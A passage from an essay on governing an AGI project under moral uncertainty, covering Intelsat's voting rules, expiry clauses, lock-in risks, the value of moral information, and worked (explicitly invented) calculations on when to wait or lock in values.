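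Intelsat handled this better because its largest member could not make certain decisions alone. Its 1964 interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, whatever the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European countries had to agree.

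Intelsat is also the best evidence that an expiry date can work. The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped its share at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system. But the Americans had expected to lose influence, and this did not threaten their security. The leader of an AGI project might have far more to lose by sharing power, and might no longer need its partners by the expiry date.

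The wording of an expiry clause affects who has the advantage in that renegotiation. *How to make the future better* proposes reauthorization clauses, which require an institution to get fresh approval after a set period. If the institution would otherwise lapse, members who want to keep it must persuade the others. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but includes no consequence for missing that deadline. If the old rules continue, the country with 52% of the equity can delay a new agreement without losing its majority.

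### Whose credences count

The worked example uses one uncertain person's credences, but a single project would affect billions of people, most of whom don't share that uncertainty. Some are sure that survival comes first, and others are equally sure that nobody has the right to decide for them.

If two governments average their credences, MEC can select an option that neither government's own credences support. For example, two governments might take only survival and process seriously. One has a credence of 0.95 in survival, so under MEC it should back the single project. The other has a credence of 0.35 and should back the staged regime. Their average is 0.65, at which MEC selects the pause. The pause may be a sensible compromise, but the reason would have to be that it treats both governments fairly. The average would be a better estimate of the moral truth only if each government regarded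 the other as an equally good judge of morality and changed its own mind.

Real governments' influence in a negotiation also depends on what they have to bargain with, whereas in moral bargaining influence comes from credence and the theorist chooses the disagreement point. When the Europeans negotiated over Intelsat, they considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology wasn't good enough and took the best deal they could get. Forethought expects countries that make essential chip equipment to have some leverage over an AGI project because they could refuse to supply it. A poor country with no such industry has little leverage, however strong its moral claim. So a negotiated treaty can satisfy the participants and still give fairness much less weight than a moral parliament would.

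A project might try to correct for this by running its own moral parliament, perhaps inside the AI systems it builds. It could give delegates to the world's poor and to future generations. But the project's governors would choose which standards got seats and how many, and people outside could not dismiss the delegates or appeal the allocation. The project would still impose one body's weights on everyone, however generous those weights were. A smaller plan has drawn a similar objection. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that the head of the Canadian company Cohere had just accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to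 who would write them.

A defender of the methods can reply that an adviser has to weigh the standards somehow. A civil servant advising a minister on a single project can't avoid the question by saying that people disagree. Recommending whatever a majority wants gives most of the weight to process, and reporting only the estimated risk of extinction gives it to survival. If she works out her own credences and tests them with several methods, others can at least see how she weighed the standards and dispute it. She can also show the minister where the answer changes, such as the point at which the stakes for survival are high enough to favour a project without terms.

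This reply is good for someone advising a body with the authority to decide, but weaker for the head of a leading company, who may be able to carry out her own recommendation before anyone else has considered it. Even if her credences were more carefully chosen than any legislature's, the people affected would still have had no say.

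## How the methods treat decisions that cannot be undone

The calculations so far have mostly kept the decision-maker's credences fixed. In practice people change their minds about morality, sometimes for good reasons, and a mistake does less harm if they can still correct it. Lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, removes the chance of correction because it stops people from acting on better moral beliefs than the ones behind the original choice.

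MacAskill and colleagues think today's moral beliefs probably need correcting. Earlier generations accepted slavery and the subjection of women as common sense, and it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get morality even broadly right.

### Events that could have permanent effects

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that today's decisions about AI could have lasting effects, though some people think these may wash out as regimes fall and values shift. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Much of history's change happened because rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, or lost power to rivals, rebels and new inventions. Advanced AI could remove all of these causes.

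His main example is a constitution enforced by AGI. A dominant government would train a system whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and would make all military and police robots obey it. It would store copies in several places so that no single attack could destroy the system. It would also occasionally reload the original version to check whether the systems in use had drifted, much as American judges might ask James Madison what he meant if he were still alive. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military systems would obey it.

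Other routes to permanent control don't need a constitution. A dictator who copied his mind into a computer could rule indefinitely, because software doesn't age, and could fill the army with copies of himself. People who could choose the next generation's preferences might make sure that it never disagreed with them. And if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever is strongest when space settlement begins could keep most of the resources for good.

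The decisive step might look temporary when it is taken. Leaders who can hold power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgment about technologies that don't yet exist, and he says he is not confident that the events will happen.

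MacAskill thinks the long-run effects of human extinction are less unusual than people suppose. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. As with AI successors, this reduction applies only under standards on which it makes no difference who carries on civilisation.

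### The value of moral information

MacAskill and colleagues give a way to measure what is lost when a decision cannot be undone, using the value of moral information. Moral information is anything, such as an argument or an experience, that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision she would make with it, minus that of the decision she would make without it.

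They apply this to the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can buy malaria nets, which provide an extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or pay for campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing a hen has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy life and the campaigns an expected 38,000, so she should choose the nets. But if she learned that the hens do matter, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years, 3.7 million more than the nets. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at $100 a year, so she should pay up to that much to find out before she spends the $10 million.

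Nobody can buy certainty about ethics, and information loses value quickly as it becomes less reliable. If she thinks the balance of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because information has value only if it could change her choice, and she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

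*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on work that resists automation, cites the economists Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument that keeping the ability to act differently has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. The paper adds that standard expected-value methods underweight this value because they treat a decision as a single event. The problem arises when the list of options leaves out later choices, and MEC avoids it if the list includes plans such as "pause, then choose again".

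The worked example, whose numbers are all invented, changes when it includes plans that depend on what the decision-maker learns later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she learns during the pause which standard is correct and can then switch to its best option, while the single project is permanent. The pause's total rises from 73 to 86.5. The project now scores higher than the pause only if the stakes for survival are more than 15.5 times those for the other standards, up from six times, because she can pause and still start the project later if survival turns out to be the correct standard.

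### Locking in now or waiting

A simpler case shows how much danger is worth accepting to keep learning. Suppose the decision-maker has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two standards. Each assigns 100 to a future built permanently on its own values and 0 to one built on the other's. Locking in the more likely standard now is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that she learns which standard is right and locks it in, and a 50% chance that she learns nothing and locks in the more likely one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

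But waiting may go wrong. A catastrophe might kill everyone, or someone else might lock in values that are worthless on both standards. If the chance of losing everything is q, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − q), which is more than 60 only if q is below 25%. In general, with a credence of p in the favoured standard and a chance L of learning the truth, waiting is better when

q < L(1 − p) ÷ [p + L(1 − p)]

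The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Credence in the favoured standard | 10% chance of learning | 50% chance | Certain to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The more confident people are, the less reason they have to wait. That is reasonable if their confidence is justified. But someone who puts 0.90 on a standard when the arguments support only 0.60 will accept only a 5% risk from waiting when she should accept 25%. Overconfident people are also probably the most likely to try to lock something in.

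What she learns may also be wrong. Suppose waiting always produces a verdict, perhaps from a long public debate, and the verdict is right 70% of the time whichever standard is correct. Following it is worth 70, so she should accept a risk of up to 14%. If the verdict is right only 60% of the time, it is not worth acting on. With a credence of 0.90 in one standard, she should ignore any verdict that is right 90% of the time or less.

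If the chance of having learned the truth and the chance of having lost everything both grow over time, a decision-maker should not wait forever. With a 5% chance each year of learning the truth and a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the best wait is about 17 years. It falls to about 7 years if the yearly risk of loss is 2%, and to zero if that risk is above roughly 3.4%.

### Permanent safety, open values

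Making an institution permanent can look worthwhile under one standard and dangerous under another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a permanent safety regime would give humanity a 95% chance of survival but lock in much of today's politics, so that the surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. A regime that later governments could revise might give an 85% chance of survival, because one of them might dismantle it. But people could correct their values, and the surviving future would be 15% as good as the best feasible one. The survival standard favours the permanent regime by 95% to 85%, and the flourishing standard favours the revisable one by 15% to 10%.

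Multiplying the two factors gives 9.5% for the permanent regime and 12.75% for the revisable one. If freedom to revise improved the surviving future only from 10% to 11%, the revisable regime would get 9.35%, less than the permanent one. So the ranking depends on how much moral progress people would make if they could still change things.

Governments might try to satisfy both standards by making only a few safety rules permanent, such as a ban on engineered pandemics, and leaving everything else open. But MacAskill thinks that even minimal shared norms could lead step by step to a more thorough lock-in, and that the surveillance that prevents bioweapons can also help leaders stay in power.

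The other two standards complicate any general preference for keeping options open. Under the process standard, even a fairly adopted permanent rule is objectionable because it binds people who never had a vote on it. Under the fairness standard, delay also causes permanent harm. A patient who dies during a pause gains nothing if the government later learns that it should have given her interests more weight.

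### Majorities that bind their successors

The number of seats each theory holds in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament changes with the decision-maker's credence in it. If some choices are permanent, the delegates in the majority have a reason to make them before they lose seats.

In the example with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the majority has 60 delegates and the minority 40. The delegates' votes on waiting depend on how they think votes turn into outcomes and whether they expect learning to favour their side. The table shows each side's expected score if waiting carries no danger.

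| What the delegates believe | Majority: decide now | Majority: wait | Minority: decide now | Minority: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins; either standard may prove right | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Most votes wins; their own standard is certainly right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| A lottery decides; either standard may prove right | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| A lottery decides; their own standard is certainly right | 60 | 80 | 40 | 70 |

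In the first row, the majority loses 20 points by waiting. These are the cases in which the decision-maker would have discovered that the minority was right. MEC counts them as a gain of 20, which is the whole advantage of waiting, while the majority's delegates count them as a defeat.

In the third row, nobody gains or loses by waiting, because a rational person can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If she did, she should already have moved it. Any danger in waiting would then lead both sides to decide at once. In the second row, the majority is also indifferent, as is someone who follows My Favourite Theory. She evaluates waiting as if her favourite standard were true, so she never sees a benefit in learning otherwise.

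Both sides have a reason to wait only in the last row, which combines Newberry and Ord's lottery with the assumption Lloyd uses to explain moral inquiry, that each theory is certain of its own truth. A parliament can therefore protect moral learning, but only if its designer gives the delegates beliefs that can't all be true.

Under Lloyd's rule that contracts follow a person's present credences, a promise she made when she favoured survival no longer binds her if she comes to favour fairness. Lock-in prevents this, because an institution that nobody can change will keep enforcing the old deal after she has stopped believing in the standard it favours.

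One fix would be to require more votes for permanent choices, as many countries do for constitutional amendments. Under a two-thirds rule, 60 of 100 delegates could not lock anything in, but 67 could. But the parliament would need to recognise which choices are permanent. Forethought finds no clear line between lock-in and other lasting effects, and leaders who extend their power by 10 years and then by 20 might never trigger the rule.

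### Bargains that need a second period

A bargain often works by letting one side win now and the other later. Suppose the first decision is whether to adopt strict safety controls, which score +60 on survival and −20 on flourishing. The second, some years later, is whether to adopt rules that open up space to many kinds of society, which score +60 on flourishing and −20 on survival. Each side would reject the other's proposal on its own, but adopting both gives each side a net gain of 40.

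If the safety controls become permanent and those in charge then refuse to open up space, flourishing loses 20 and survival keeps its 60. When the chance of this exceeds two-thirds, the expected gain for flourishing is negative, so its side should reject the deal. The side that gets its share first also has a reason to want the second period cancelled.

Technology might help solve this problem. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that superintelligence could make contracts between groups iron-clad. An AGI that can enforce a constitution forever can also enforce a promise to share power later, so it could either remove the second period or guarantee it.

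Waiting can make bargains harder as well. People who are not yet rich want many things they can have enough of, such as health and comfort, and a Nash bargain struck now could give them most of what they want using few resources. Once they have these things, some may want as many galaxies as they can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the same procedure could produce very different results depending on when it takes place. Someone hoping to reserve most of the universe for a moral purpose may do better to bargain early, even though she will know less about which purpose is right.

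### Whether reflection would bring agreement

The value of waiting depends on whether people would learn anything and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. Today's moral views agree on things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. With advanced technology, people could pursue their goals much more precisely, so small differences between moral views could matter much more. For example, a life designed for the most pleasure would look very different from one designed to satisfy the most preferences.

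They also argue that neither main view about the nature of morality makes agreement likely. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may strike most people as alien, and they may refuse to act on it or prefer not to find out. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people may choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians already do with human advisers.

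The argument only partly weakens the case for waiting. A person who rejects moral facts can read "learning which standard is right" as learning what she would value after careful reflection, an interpretation Forethought offers for the whole series, so the calculation still works for a single decision-maker. But a government can't assume that a pause will bring its citizens closer to agreement. A public debate might leave a 60–40 split unchanged and make both sides more certain of their views.

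Groups that never agree could still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they hoped for. Such trades are most promising when the groups care about different things. Two religions that want the same resources to worship different gods have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist. Groups also have little to gain from trade when each has its own very specific best use for every galaxy.

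Threats can distort bargaining. Someone who doesn't care about animals could promise to mistreat large numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. In the Nash formula, a threat works by changing the disagreement point. Suppose two groups with equal weight divide 100 units, and each would get nothing if talks failed. They split the units evenly. If one group can credibly threaten to lower the other's score to −40 while lowering its own to −10, the formula gives the threatening group 65 units. This problem doesn't arise among the standards one person holds, because the theorist chooses the disagreement point, but it can arise between governments or companies.

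On views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, even a few threats that are carried out could cancel most of a good future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely, and that little is published about it because publicity could encourage threats. If they are right about the problem's importance, a rule against threats would be among the better candidates for early lock-in. However, they are unsure whether the parties would accept such a rule or whether it would last.

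### The case against waiting

A sceptic can object that no choice leaves the future open. A pause keeps today's governments and companies in place, and inspecting every large computing centre requires powers that they could use to entrench themselves. An open future also favours some values over others. Groups that save more and have more children will gradually control more of the world, whether or not their values are good, and some ideas might spread because they are hard to abandon. If nobody sets rules for settling other star systems, the first to arrive may keep them.

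However, a pause can also help values keep changing. Ageing has always removed rulers and let new generations think differently. A pause that delays life extension and the design of new minds would let this continue, but the people who die would lose a great deal.

The sceptic also worries that worse actors will catch up. In the calculation with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose waiting carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and, if that is avoided, a 15% chance that a dictatorship locks in its own values first. The combined risk is about 28%, just above the 25% limit, so she should act now.

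Still, this comparison treats waiting as risky but assumes that lock-in always works. If an attempt to lock in the favoured standard has a 20% chance of producing something worthless, acting now is worth 48 instead of 60. If waiting would remove this danger, the limit rises from 25% to 40%. If the danger stays the same, the limit stays at 25%, so the sceptic's case is stronger when delay doesn't make the attempt safer.

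Any side can also invoke the fear of worse successors. Forethought notes that a liberal might think it reckless to leave power open to future fascists, and a fascist could reason the same way about future liberals. A government that acts on this fear gives its rivals reason to hurry too, which makes waiting riskier for all of them.
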